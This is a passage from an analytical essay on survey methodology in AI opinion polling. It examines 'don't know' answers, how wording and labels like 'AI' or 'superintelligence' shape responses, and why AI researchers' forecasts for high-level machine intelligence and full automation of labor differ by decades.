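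Only 2 to 22 people chose "I don't understand" for any one scenario, at most about 3% of those asked. Yet 206 people, 7% of all respondents, gave forecasts in which the probability of an event fell as the timeframe grew longer. Someone might, for example, give a 60% chance that AI will reach a milestone within 10 years and a 40% chance that it will do so within 20. Both can't be right, because anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20. The survey team discarded these answers.

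Some of the 206 respondents may have been careless, but others may have misread the question. Someone who takes "by 2043" to mean "around 2043" and expects the event sooner can sensibly give a lower probability for a later date. In that case the discarded answers contained real opinions, and clearer wording could have kept them in the data.

The check catches most random answers. Three different numbers in random order rise from first to last one time in six, so someone who answered two such questions at random would pass both one time in 36. The check cannot catch someone who has never considered the matter and enters 10%, 30% and 60% because those look reasonable. Such answers are probably more common than random ones, since many respondents had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. A 96% response rate is therefore evidence that researchers are willing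 to give forecasts, but not that they had any before the survey.

### What the public is unsure about

Public uncertainty varies a great deal by question. The Annenberg figures below come from two rounds of a probability panel, in February–March and June–July 2026. The YouGov figures come from 1,099 members of its opt-in panel, surveyed in the spring. All the questions appear to have offered "not sure" as an answer.

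| Question | Survey | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on jobs over ten years | Annenberg | 7% |
| How much AI will affect society | YouGov | 7% |
| How much AI will affect the respondent's own life | YouGov | 14% |
| AI's effect on the economy over ten years | Annenberg | 17% |
| Concern that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 18% |
| Whether AI will become more intelligent than people | YouGov | 19% |
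| AI's effect on household utility costs over ten years | Annenberg | 26% |
| Whether AI will become conscious | YouGov | 27% |
| AI's effect on US competition with China over ten years | Annenberg | 30% |
| Whether humans could know that an AI was conscious | YouGov | 46% |

More people are usually unsure about remote and technical questions than about everyday ones. However, 26% could not say how AI would affect their electricity bill, and people were twice as likely to be unsure about AI's effect on their own lives as about its effect on society. Uncertainty may depend more on whether people have heard an account of how AI could affect the outcome. Almost everyone has heard that AI will take jobs, but the link between data centres and utility bills is less familiar.

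YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals at 22 activities, from translation to surgery, and how it will compare in a decade. The "not sure" share averaged about 20% across the activities for both questions. If people answered only when they had some basis for it, more of them should have been unsure about the future. Nobody knows much about AI surgeons in 2036, so many of the other 80% must be extrapolating from an impression of AI today or guessing.

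Elected officials are often unsure as well. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. They most often answered "don't know" about AI's effect on international conflicts (26%), the chance of a war between great powers (24%) and the US economy (22%). But 52% said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, so at least half of that group must have given an opinion even on international conflicts. This is not necessarily a fault, since having an expectation takes less knowledge than making a decision.

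Some groups say "not sure" much more than others. In the YouGov poll, 18% of women and 10% of men were unsure how much AI would affect their own lives, as were 23% of people over 65, 18% of people without a degree and 8% of graduates. Women may know less about AI on average, or men may be more willing to answer regardless of how much they know. British men were twice as likely as women to give an opinion on the fictitious act, which supports the second explanation.

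In the Annenberg survey in the summer, 15% of people who had not used AI in the past month were unsure whether its effect on the country would be good or bad, compared with 5% of heavy users. Non-users were also more likely to expect a negative effect, at 54% against 29% of heavy users. Excluding the unsure raises these figures to 64% and 31%, which widens the gap from 25 points to 33. A chart that leaves out "not sure" would therefore make the two groups look further apart than they do in the full results.

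### One headline, recalculated

Excluding "don't know" can also change a headline considerably. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports a poll in which 63% agreed that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence (how respondents understood that word is a separate problem), 16% disagreed and 21% did not know. YouGov ran the poll online among 1,118 American voters in September 2023 for a think tank that campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

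| Treatment of the 21% who did not know | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Included, as published | 63% | 16% |
| Excluded | 80% | 20% |
| All counted as against | 63% | 37% |
| All counted as for | 84% | 16% |

"Four in five voters with an opinion want to prevent superintelligence" and "63% of voters want to prevent superintelligence" describe the same answers. The first sounds much stronger, and it misleads readers who miss the words "with an opinion". For most purposes 63% is the better figure, because it includes undecided voters in the total. It would still be a majority if all of them opposed prevention.

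This result is more vulnerable to opinions formed on the spot. Suppose some of the 79% who took a side were guessing, and their guesses split evenly. Only 16% were against, so at most 16% guessed "against" and another 16% guessed "for". That leaves at least 47% with a real opinion in favour. With evenly split guesses, considered support could therefore be below half of all voters, but real supporters would still outnumber real opponents. If guessers lean towards agreeing, as the two polls on a pause suggest they might, considered support could be lower still.

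"Don't know" answers also distort comparisons between policies. In a July 2023 poll for the same think tank, 56% of voters favoured a federal agency to regulate AI, 14% opposed one and 30% were unsure, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. Among people with an opinion, creating an agency and preventing superintelligence both have 80% support. Preventing superintelligence looks 7 points more popular only because fewer people were unsure about it.

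The September poll also fits the pattern of remote and everyday questions. The sponsor's announcement, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, gives the two main answers to several questions. Only 13% chose neither answer when asked whether political advertisements should disclose their use of AI, compared with 32% when asked whether to focus on powerful unknown threats or weaker known ones.

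### Whether people are making up their minds

Americans seem less unsure about AI than they were. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) tracks a question in which people choose between two statements. One is that AI has great potential to improve their lives, and the other is that it poses significant risks, such as losing jobs or privacy. The "not sure" share fell from about 16% to 9%. The share choosing risk rose from 33% to 49%, and the share choosing potential fell from 52% to 43%. Research!America dates the first round to 2020 in one place and August 2023 in another, so the speed of the change is unclear.

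The organisation concludes that people are becoming more concerned as they learn more. But its question does not measure what people have learned, and they can stop saying "not sure" just because the term has become familiar. Similarly, more people gave an opinion on the Public Affairs Act once a president's name was attached to it, even though they knew no more about it.

Still, familiarity alone does not explain why opinion moved toward concern. The fall in "not sure" can account for at most about half of the 16-point rise in concern, so the rest must reflect a net shift away from seeing AI's potential. News about job losses may have acted as a cue, as Clinton's name did. But AI is real, unlike the fictitious act, and a worry that people pick up from the news can become a real opinion.

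Repeated interviews give some evidence that broad opinions about AI are more than guesses. The Annenberg researchers questioned 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. Their expectations of AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two rounds, whereas pure guessing would give roughly zero. Their reports of how often they used AI were barely more stable, at 0.66. Opinions can also change without people hearing more about AI. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI went from 78% to 76%.

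The 0.64 covers only the 1,089 people who gave an opinion both times. The other 152 are 12% of the panel, although only 8% or 9% were unsure in any one round. Roughly half of the people who were unsure in one round must therefore have had an opinion in the other, and some of them went from having an opinion to being unsure. People are often unsure only temporarily, so a small fall in the "Not sure" share does not mean that the same undecided people have since formed opinions.

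More people probably have an opinion on whether AI is good or bad for them than a few years ago, even if it is a shallow one. A similar fall in "don't know" answers about machine consciousness or competition with China would be harder to trust, because most people have little to base an answer on. Pollsters could test this by asking about an invented AI law in each round of a survey. If "don't know" answers fell as fast for the invented law as for the real questions, people would have become more willing to answer without having formed more opinions.

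## What respondents take "AI" to mean

People with firm opinions about AI may be judging different things. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults "what is the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind" and sorted their short, open-ended answers into categories. Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI and large language models (6%). No other named category passed 4%. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and driverless cars each got less than 0.5%. Another 16% gave answers that fit no category, and 8% gave no answer.

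Chatbots, images and videos, and generative AI together make up 42% of the answers. Respondents to a 2026 poll are therefore most likely to take "AI" to mean systems that produce text or pictures, though a majority did not name these first. About one person in twelve gave a science-fiction answer. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) lists "The Terminator" and "2001: A Space Odyssey" among these answers.

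### What an open question can and cannot show

An open question has no answer list, so it cannot suggest an answer, but it records only the first thing that comes to mind. Someone who types "ChatGPT" may think of drones when a later question mentions war. In the same survey, 49% of adults said they used chatbots, so many users must have named something else first. Pew also explained that some doorbells, vacuums and thermostats use AI, and asked whether people owned one. Among all adults, 18% reported an AI doorbell, 13% an AI vacuum and 11% an AI thermostat, yet the published categories for the open question include none for household devices. People will accept that something is AI when told so, even if they would not have thought of it themselves.

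Pew's request for a "type of artificial intelligence" also favours answers that name a product or a technology, but 4% of respondents instead gave a negative view of AI and 1% mentioned work or jobs. The question probably undercounts people who think of AI in terms of its consequences, such as losing their job.

Until 2025, Pew introduced its question on how much people had heard about AI with a short definition, which described AI as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples. Pew dropped the definition in 2026, when the open question came right after this one. If Pew had kept it, more people might have named voice assistants. The share who had heard "a lot" about AI barely changed, from 47% to 48%, but that question would not have detected a change in what people took "AI" to mean.

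People who name the same AI product may still hold different beliefs about what kind of thing it is. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected metaphors for AI from Americans. The most common were a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%) and a robot (8%). About 1% compared AI to a god. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot from before ChatGPT's release in which 250 people defined AI in their own words. Their definitions fell into four themes: AI imitates human intelligence, humans create it, it is computation, and it is a sentient, autonomous entity. Two people could both name ChatGPT in Pew's survey while one regards it as a calculator and the other as a mind. They might agree that it is useful for writing emails but disagree about whether it could want anything.

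### Thinking about oneself or about society

The newsletter Second Raven tried to connect people's interpretations to their answers. On 30 October 2025 it asked a census-matched sample of 500 American adults whether they agreed with the Ipsos statement that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked respondents what they had pictured. Most had thought of tools like ChatGPT or Gemini, while others mentioned virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools.

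Answers varied most with whether people had considered effects on society or only effects on individuals. Among those who had considered only effects on individuals, such as saving time or finding information, 62% agreed with the statement and 10% disagreed. The other 36% of the sample had considered at least some effects on society, such as job losses, surveillance or gains going mostly to large companies. Of these, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

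The overall result is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size. For agreement this gives 0.64 × 62% + 0.36 × 31%, or about 51%, and for disagreement 0.64 × 10% + 0.36 × 39%, or about 20%. These match the published 50% and 20% apart from rounding. The same calculation gives the total for any other mix of the two groups, if the percentages within each group stay the same.

| Share who considered society | Agree | Disagree |
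|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 10% |
| 36%, as observed | 51% | 20% |
| 60% | 43% | 27% |
| Everyone | 31% | 39% |

If 60% of people had considered society, agreement would have dropped by about 7 points without anyone in either group becoming more pessimistic. A news story about layoffs on the morning of a poll could conceivably cause this.

Second Raven says that its findings explain why Ipsos and Pew got such different results, but the table doesn't support this. In the Ipsos survey, 41% disagreed with the same statement. Even if everyone in the newsletter's sample had considered society, only 39% would have disagreed. Something else must separate the newsletter's survey from Ipsos's, perhaps the sample or the answer options, since 30% of the newsletter's respondents took neither side, compared with 17% of Ipsos's. The newsletter's survey also didn't include Pew's question, so it provides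 no evidence of what people picture when they answer it.

It also claims that the results were "determined entirely by what the respondent was thinking about". The 31-point gap in agreement between the groups is far too large to be chance, given a margin of error of about 9 points, but nobody assigned people to the groups at random. Some people probably disagreed because they were thinking about society. Others may have already disliked AI and therefore paid more attention to news about its social effects. The interview also came after the answer, so people who had just said that AI does more harm than good may have cited job losses to justify their answer. Heavy users of AI might both like it and think of it mainly as a personal tool. Second Raven ran the study and uses it to recommend AI-led interviews, so an independent replication would be welcome.

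Pew's February survey allows a rough check, because it asked the same people how they expected AI to affect society and themselves over the next 20 years. For society, 16% expected a positive impact and 40% a negative one. For themselves, 23% expected a positive impact and 31% a negative one. The positive share was therefore 7 points lower for society and the negative share 9 points higher, whereas Second Raven's two groups differed by 31 and 29 points. The two surveys used different questions, and people may give similar answers to similar questions asked in a row. Still, the comparison suggests that much of Second Raven's gap comes from differences between the people in each group. A proper test would randomly assign half of a sample to think about their own lives before answering and the other half to think about society.

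### Four words for ten products

Some experiments have varied only the word. *General attitudes toward AI* reports two from Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. In one, each respondent was asked to tick which of ten products used a technology chosen at random from AI, automation, machine learning and robotics. The survey didn't define these terms, and all ten products used AI or machine learning.

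Among respondents who were asked about "AI", 64% ticked social robots, 63% virtual assistants such as Siri, 56% driverless cars, 55% smart speakers and 54% autonomous drones. Fewer than half ticked Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging or the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon. In 2018, most people thought of AI as something that talked or moved, and did not count software they used every day. Which term respondents saw made a statistically significant difference for every one of the ten products except social robots, even after Zhang and Dafoe tightened the threshold to allow for running ten tests. The difference was largest for industrial robots, followed by Google Search.

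Zhang and Dafoe offer three explanations for why people missed so many products: they may not have known how the products worked, they may have stopped thinking of a technology as AI once it became ordinary (the "AI effect"), or they may not have read the list properly. Among respondents asked about "robotics", only 68% ticked industrial robots and 62% ticked social robots, even though both items have "robots" in their names. If about a third of respondents miss items this easy, the 63% who ticked virtual assistants as AI may be nearly everyone who was paying attention.

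*Appendix C* of the same survey tests this third explanation using completion time, which had a median of 13 minutes. Zhang and Dafoe describe both very fast and very slow respondents as inattentive. In their regression, people ticked 0.14 more products for each minute they spent, and 0.14 fewer for each minute they were above or below the median. Above 13 minutes the two effects cancel out, so by this estimate taking longer made no difference. Below 13 minutes they add up to 0.28 products a minute, so someone who finished in 5 minutes would tick about 2.2 fewer products than someone who took 13. The largest effect of any word was smaller, as people who got "automation" ticked about one more product than people who got "AI".

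This is a correlation, and people who know little about technology may also hurry through a survey about it. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about claims that the public doesn't know what AI is. Some of that apparent ignorance may be haste, which affects any question that asks people to tick everything that applies.

Zhang and Dafoe's other experiment tested attitudes, using a statement from a 2017 European survey. They asked a random third of their sample whether AI was a technology that required "careful management". Another third read "robots" and the rest "AI and robots". Overall, 82% agreed and 6% disagreed, with no statistically significant differences between versions. On a scale that appears to run from −2 to 2, "robots" scored 0.09 lower than "AI", with a margin of error of 0.10. The "don't know" share was also similar, at 11% for AI, 10% for robots and 13% for both.

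The null result is solid, but the statement was poorly suited to detecting an effect. Hardly anyone objects to careful management, and more than eight in ten people agreed whatever the wording. That left little room for a more worrying word to raise agreement.

### The same system under different names

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) studied what people picture and how they judge it. In a first experiment, 397 people, most of them British, each rated one of ten terms on several five-point scales. The term shown accounted for 44% of the variation in ratings of how familiar the term was, 36% for how tangible the thing seemed, 18% for its capability, 14% each for how controllable and how human-like it was, and 11% for its complexity.

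People found AI less familiar than a computer program (2.98 against 3.80), less controllable (3.52 against 3.91) and more human-like (2.39 against 1.76). They also found it more capable than an algorithm (4.01 against 3.74). But when the same people compared the technology with humans at thirteen tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, no term's ratings differed significantly from those for "artificial intelligence". The largest gap was 0.14 points, while ratings of different tasks were up to 1.8 points apart. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison made people think of every term as "not a human".

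A second experiment used two short descriptions of a workplace from an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee. In one, a system assigns a factory employee called Chris to check a machine part. In the other, it evaluates Chris's work at a call centre from recordings of his calls. Each of the 622 participants read one description, with one of six names for the system or with a human manager in its place. They then rated how fair the decision was and how much they trusted it, from 1 to 7. Each average in the table comes from 40 to 48 people.

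| Who or what decides | Fairness, evaluating work | Trust, evaluating work | Fairness, assigning work | Trust, assigning work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
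| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |

Respondents gave "artificial intelligence" the worst ratings for evaluating Chris's work. They rated a "sophisticated statistical model" about a point higher on both fairness and trust, and an "algorithm" 0.7 points higher on fairness and 0.6 on trust. The paper describes these differences as overall effects of the words, but its regression estimates them only for the evaluation task. When the system only assigned work, "algorithm" had no clear advantage over "AI", and the statistical model was rated lowest.

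The task mattered much more than the name. Respondents rated AI's fairness 2.6 points higher for assigning work than for evaluating it. On a seven-question scale of whether the procedure was just, the names made no significant difference. The advantage of "algorithm" over "AI" would also not be significant under the stricter threshold that Zhang and Dafoe used for multiple tests, though the advantage of the statistical model would be.

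Langer and colleagues argue that word choice can determine whether one study confirms another. Lee had found no significant difference in trust between a manager and an algorithm that assigned work. Langer's team also found none for a "computer program" or a "robot", but found lower trust for the other four terms, including "algorithm", the word Lee had used. The different results for "algorithm" must therefore come from something other than the word, such as the participants, the year or chance. The general warning is reasonable, but this example doesn't demonstrate it.

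The name given to a technology can also affect how people see those who use it. Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, gathered 18,758 answers to one-question surveys in 2020 and 2021. Some people rated their trust in the leaders of American police precincts, for example, and others rated precincts "that use Artificial Intelligence systems". Mentioning AI lowered trust in the police from 4.53 to 3.73 on a seven-point scale. It lowered trust in companies by 0.42, lowered trust in hospitals by less, and slightly raised trust in government agencies.

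Most of this comparison is between AI and no technology, so it measures the effect of mentioning AI. But Collins and Jones also tried "machine learning", which in most cases reduced trust in an institution less than "Artificial Intelligence" did. Few people could explain the difference between the two terms, so the gap in trust probably reflects associations with the words. *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence* also reports that terms for the technology affected people's anxiety in an experiment with 552 participants, and that people had a positive bias toward the term "computers".

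### Human-like language

Many critics object less to the name than to descriptions of AI systems that "think", "decide" or "hallucinate", which they worry lead the public to overestimate the technology. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read about large language models and others about the recommendation systems behind sites like YouTube. The articles on each technology came in two versions, one with human-like language and one without. For example, one version included the statement that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

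The team compared how much opinions had shifted under each version, on thirteen measures covering responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society. It used Bayes factors for the comparison. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the results were five times as likely if the language made no difference as under the alternative. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence.

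When the two technologies were combined, twelve of the thirteen measures gave evidence against an effect and one was inconclusive. The results were less clear for each technology alone. For language models, seven measures gave evidence against an effect, five were inconclusive, and one gave weak evidence that the wording affected how people rated AI as a teacher. An earlier experiment, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), asked people which of two invented products they would trust more. Hou and colleagues report that human-like descriptions made no overall difference in that experiment either.

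A study can also find no effect because its participants' opinions are hard to shift. To check for this, Hou's team had a fifth group of 97 people read articles on catastrophic risks from AI. This group's view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change). Its confidence in safety testing also fell, though part of the drop may have come from using different questions on that topic before and after the reading. Even these articles had no clear effect on whether people expected humans to lose control of AI.

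One weakness of the study is that Hou and colleagues excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test after the reading. This removed 19% of those who read the neutral text about language models, 12.5% of those who read the human-like version and about 5% of those who read about recommendation systems. The neutral text may have been harder to follow, in which case the remaining readers of the two versions were no longer quite comparable. The study also covers only one sitting of under an hour, while the critics mostly worry about years of exposure.

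### When the label changes attitudes

The term a survey uses can evidently change what people picture without changing their opinion. Langer and colleagues tested "AI" and "computer program" in both of their experiments. People pictured AI as strange and somewhat human-like, and a computer program as familiar and under control, but their ratings of fairness and trust did not differ significantly between the two terms in either task. Similarly, Pew's change of wording moved the concerned share by only one point in 2022.

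The label had its largest effects on attitudes where people knew almost nothing else about the system and already had doubts about the use. Both were true of the call centre, where a machine judged a person's work and the label was the only clue to how it did so. Mentioning AI also reduced trust in the police far more than trust in hospitals. Langer's team proposes that people examine the label more closely when they are surprised that a machine is doing the job. This explanation fits their data, but they arrived at it afterwards and have not tested it. It would also fit the null results, since Hou's participants had several pages of other information and Zhang and Dafoe's statement about careful management was not surprising.

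Swapping one common term for another is therefore unlikely to change the results of a general poll question about AI by much. The choice of term is more likely to affect answers to a question about an unfamiliar and sensitive use, such as AI that decides who gets parole. If the question gives no details of the system, respondents could answer noticeably differently when it says "statistical model" instead of "artificial intelligence". All of this evidence concerns existing or ordinary-sounding systems, and terms for future machines, such as "superintelligence", may have different effects.

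Experiments on labels also leave Second Raven's main question open. They show what happens when different people read different words, but in most polls everyone reads the same word and pictures different things. To measure the effect of those differences, a researcher has to keep the word the same and randomly vary what it refers to. Zhang and Dafoe's survey came close to doing this, though not by design. It showed each respondent five examples of AI, drawn at random from a list of 14 that included translation and the diagnosis of disease, before asking whether they supported the development of AI. Overall, 41% supported it and 22% opposed it. Comparing support among respondents who saw different examples would show how much people's idea of AI alone can change their answers.

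## What respondents take "superintelligence" and "human-level AI" to mean

When a poll asks about "AI", most people can think of a product they have used, but they can't when it asks about "superintelligence" or "human-level AI". They depend instead on the pollster's definition, if there is one, or on whatever the words suggest. People in the industry also use the words differently. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes Guy Zidkia, who runs an AI company, as describing superintelligence as intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". A machine slightly better than the best humans in virtually every field would fit Zidkia's description but fall far short of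 Wang's.

### What the definitions settle

A definition of advanced AI can specify how many tasks the machine does, how well it does them compared with people, whether it works without human help and whether it does physical work. The ESPAI definition comes closest to specifying all four. Grace and colleagues told researchers that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore any advantage of simply being human, as in jury service, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people adopt.

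Zhang and Dafoe used the same term for a less demanding idea in their 2018 survey. The chapter *High-level machine intelligence* defines it as machines that can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". Read literally, this is a very low standard for specialised work. The median human cannot remove an appendix or translate Finnish, so a machine that did both badly would still meet it. Respondents may well have assumed a comparison with the median surgeon or translator, a far higher standard that the definition does not rule out.

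Other pollsters have asked about AI further above the human level. In 2023 YouGov asked Britons about AI far more intelligent than the smartest humans, and 42% expected it to treat people poorly, while 15% expected it to treat them well. The communications firm Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered American voters in late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the firm defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. In that poll, 58% opposed companies building such AI, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

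| Term and survey | Breadth | Level | Autonomy | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, ESPAI | Every task | Better and cheaper than human workers | "Unaided" | Implied by "every task" |
| HLMI, Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | Almost all economically relevant tasks | Better than the median human | Left open | Implied, but the only example is a travel agent's questions |
| Human-level AI, Zhang and Dafoe's 2017 pilot | Left open | As good as the average human | Left open | Left open |
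| AI in YouGov's British question, 2023 | Left open | Far above the smartest humans | Left open | Left open |
| Superintelligent AI, Bryson Gillette, 2026 | Nearly everything | "Smarter than humans", without saying which humans | Left open | Left open, and all the examples are mental |

The British question does not specify whether the AI is autonomous, but it partly assumes so, since an AI can treat people well or badly only if it has some power over them. Someone who pictures a brilliant program that only answers questions would struggle to answer. The Bryson Gillette question about control has a similar problem.

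It is hard to tell from published accounts of two other American surveys what respondents were judging. PC Gamer says the 2023 question to voters was about "delaying" superintelligence, but reports that 63% wanted to prevent it. It also says superintelligence here means artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term many people use for AI that matches humans across most tasks. Delaying AI that is as capable as a person is a much milder aim than preventing AI that is more capable than everyone, but the article presents the same 63% as support for both.

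The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 and gave them brief descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. Its summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports the answers without those descriptions. It describes the 57% who oppose developing expert-level AI under current conditions as opposing "human-level AI systems", and it puts the forecasts under a heading about "transformative AI". Zhang and Dafoe define human-level by reference to the median person, and experts are by definition unusual, so a journalist who reads only the summary could easily misreport which kind of AI respondents were judging.

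### Whether people take a definition in

Respondents may not use a definition even when the survey prints one. The Future of Life Institute measured how well respondents understood AI so that it could compare groups, and it reported in its summary that people who knew more about AI tended to see both benefits and dangers. It did not report there how many respondents understood the terms "superintelligence" and "human-level AI", which is different from knowing about AI in general.

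Respondents in the same survey treated superhuman AI as more distant and more worrying than expert-level AI, which is some indirect evidence that they distinguish the two terms. The same share, 49%, expected expert-level AI within two years and superhuman AI within five. While 57% wanted expert-level AI halted until proven safe or never developed, 64% said this of superhuman AI. But anyone who sees both terms in one questionnaire can guess which is supposed to be more advanced. Showing each term to a different half of the sample would test whether people tell them apart without that hint.

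Zhang and Dafoe's respondents also distinguished only moderately between ordinary AI and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they had just read about. Support was 41% for developing AI and 31% for developing HLMI, and average support was 0.24 points lower for HLMI on a five-point scale. Answers to the two questions correlated at 0.61, nearly as high as the 0.64 between answers to the same question in the two Annenberg rounds. However, answers given in a single sitting tend to agree more. Many respondents probably applied their general feeling about AI to HLMI.

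Definitions also matter when comparing the public with experts. In 2018, the median public respondent gave HLMI a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. Combined using the ESPAI's method, the public's answers give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers in the 2016 ESPAI. Some of this 35-year gap could come from the wording, because the researchers had read a stricter definition. Zhang and Dafoe doubt this because they think the gap is too large for the definitions' different levels of machine intelligence to explain, and because they found similarly early forecasts in a 2017 pilot, which they say used the ESPAI's definition.

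Neither reason is convincing. The wording they print for the pilot describes computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", which is a lower standard than the ESPAI's. Wording can also have a larger effect than the argument from size implies, since two similar questions in the 2016 ESPAI produced answers 75 years apart.

Some of the gap between the public and experts is probably real. In a 2018 paper, Toby Walsh surveyed AI experts and readers of a news article about AI. The median expert put the 50% date at 2061, and the median reader put it at 2039. If both groups answered the same question, the definition doesn't explain this 22-year difference. But the 195 people in Zhang and Dafoe's sample with a degree in computer science or engineering gave a median of 50% by 2028, close to the whole sample's 54%, so technical training made little difference among people who had read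 the same wording. Showing the public's definition to a random half of the experts in a survey would show how much the wording contributes.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

The ESPAI's similar questions are the best evidence that even specialists can read a careful definition in unintended ways. Besides HLMI, the survey asks about full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. Both definitions include the remark about juries and the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The table shows the year by which researchers, on average, gave each a 50% chance of arriving.

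| Survey | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations (FAOL) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In all three surveys, the researchers' answers put FAOL later than HLMI, although the definitions suggest it should come no later. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. FAOL might even come earlier, because its definition requires only that suitable machines "could be built".

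The two questions also produced different trends. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for all tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for all occupations moved 28 years later. Both moved earlier in 2023, so the shift toward earlier dates is easier to trust than either date. A newspaper could have used the 2023 survey to report either that AI researchers expected machines to surpass humans at everything within 25 years or that they expected it to take until the next century.

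Researchers also estimated what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they entered it. At that rate, the median respondent's field would reach human-level performance in 19 years, close to the 24 years forecast for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This slightly favours the HLMI date, though each researcher was describing one field rather than all human work. Both forecasts are now three years old, and their dates may well be too late. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for the arrival of general human-level AI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 by 2025.

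The survey team's method of combining answers could inflate the 69-year gap. The team averages everyone's probabilities for each year and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. If 40% of respondents thought full automation was centuries away, the other 60% would have to average 83% for the overall average to reach 50%. A minority who expect very late dates can therefore make the reported year much later, and the typical researcher may expect a smaller gap. The team's published data can be used to check this.

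### Why the occupations date is so much later

Grace and her colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They point out that the questions differed in more than the words "tasks" and "occupations", and may have brought different things to mind. At least five explanations are possible.

Respondents may take "task" to mean something short and self-contained, like the benchmarks on which AI researchers test their systems. A job also involves dealing with exceptions, remembering what happened last month and taking the blame when something goes wrong. These are tasks too, but respondents may think of them only when they imagine a person at work. A survey could test this by asking half the sample when machines will be able to replace surgeons, and the other half when machines will be able to do every task that surgeons do. If the second group gave much earlier dates, that would suggest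 the word "task" makes the work seem easier.

Researchers would give an earlier date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than for full automation of labor (FAOL) if the word "intelligence" made them think only of mental work, while "labor" reminded them of jobs such as building and cleaning. This probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because in 2023 they gave machines at least an even chance of being able to fold laundry within ten years. The gap is also wider at higher probabilities. The 10% dates were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, but the 50% dates were 69 years apart. A fixed delay, such as an extra decade to build good robots, would have produced the same gap at both probabilities. Adding "including all physical work" to the HLMI definition for a random half of respondents would show whether they had overlooked it.

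Unions, regulators and customers could keep people in work long after machines were able to replace them. Both groups were told to disregard such delays in adoption, so the delays can explain the gap only if people who read about occupations found the instruction harder to follow. That is plausible, since "full automation of labor" sounds like a society in which nobody has a job. Researchers could test this by asking for two dates, one for when machines could do all jobs and another for when they actually would. If the first date came out much earlier than 2116, people had been including adoption delays in their single answer.

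**Disruption.** Only the HLMI question came with the instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Researchers answering about occupations were free to allow for a world war or a collapse of research funding. Suppose this were the only difference, and let *d* be the chance they gave to a disruption that prevents automation by a given year. Then

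P(FAOL by that year) = (1 − *d*) × P(HLMI by that year)

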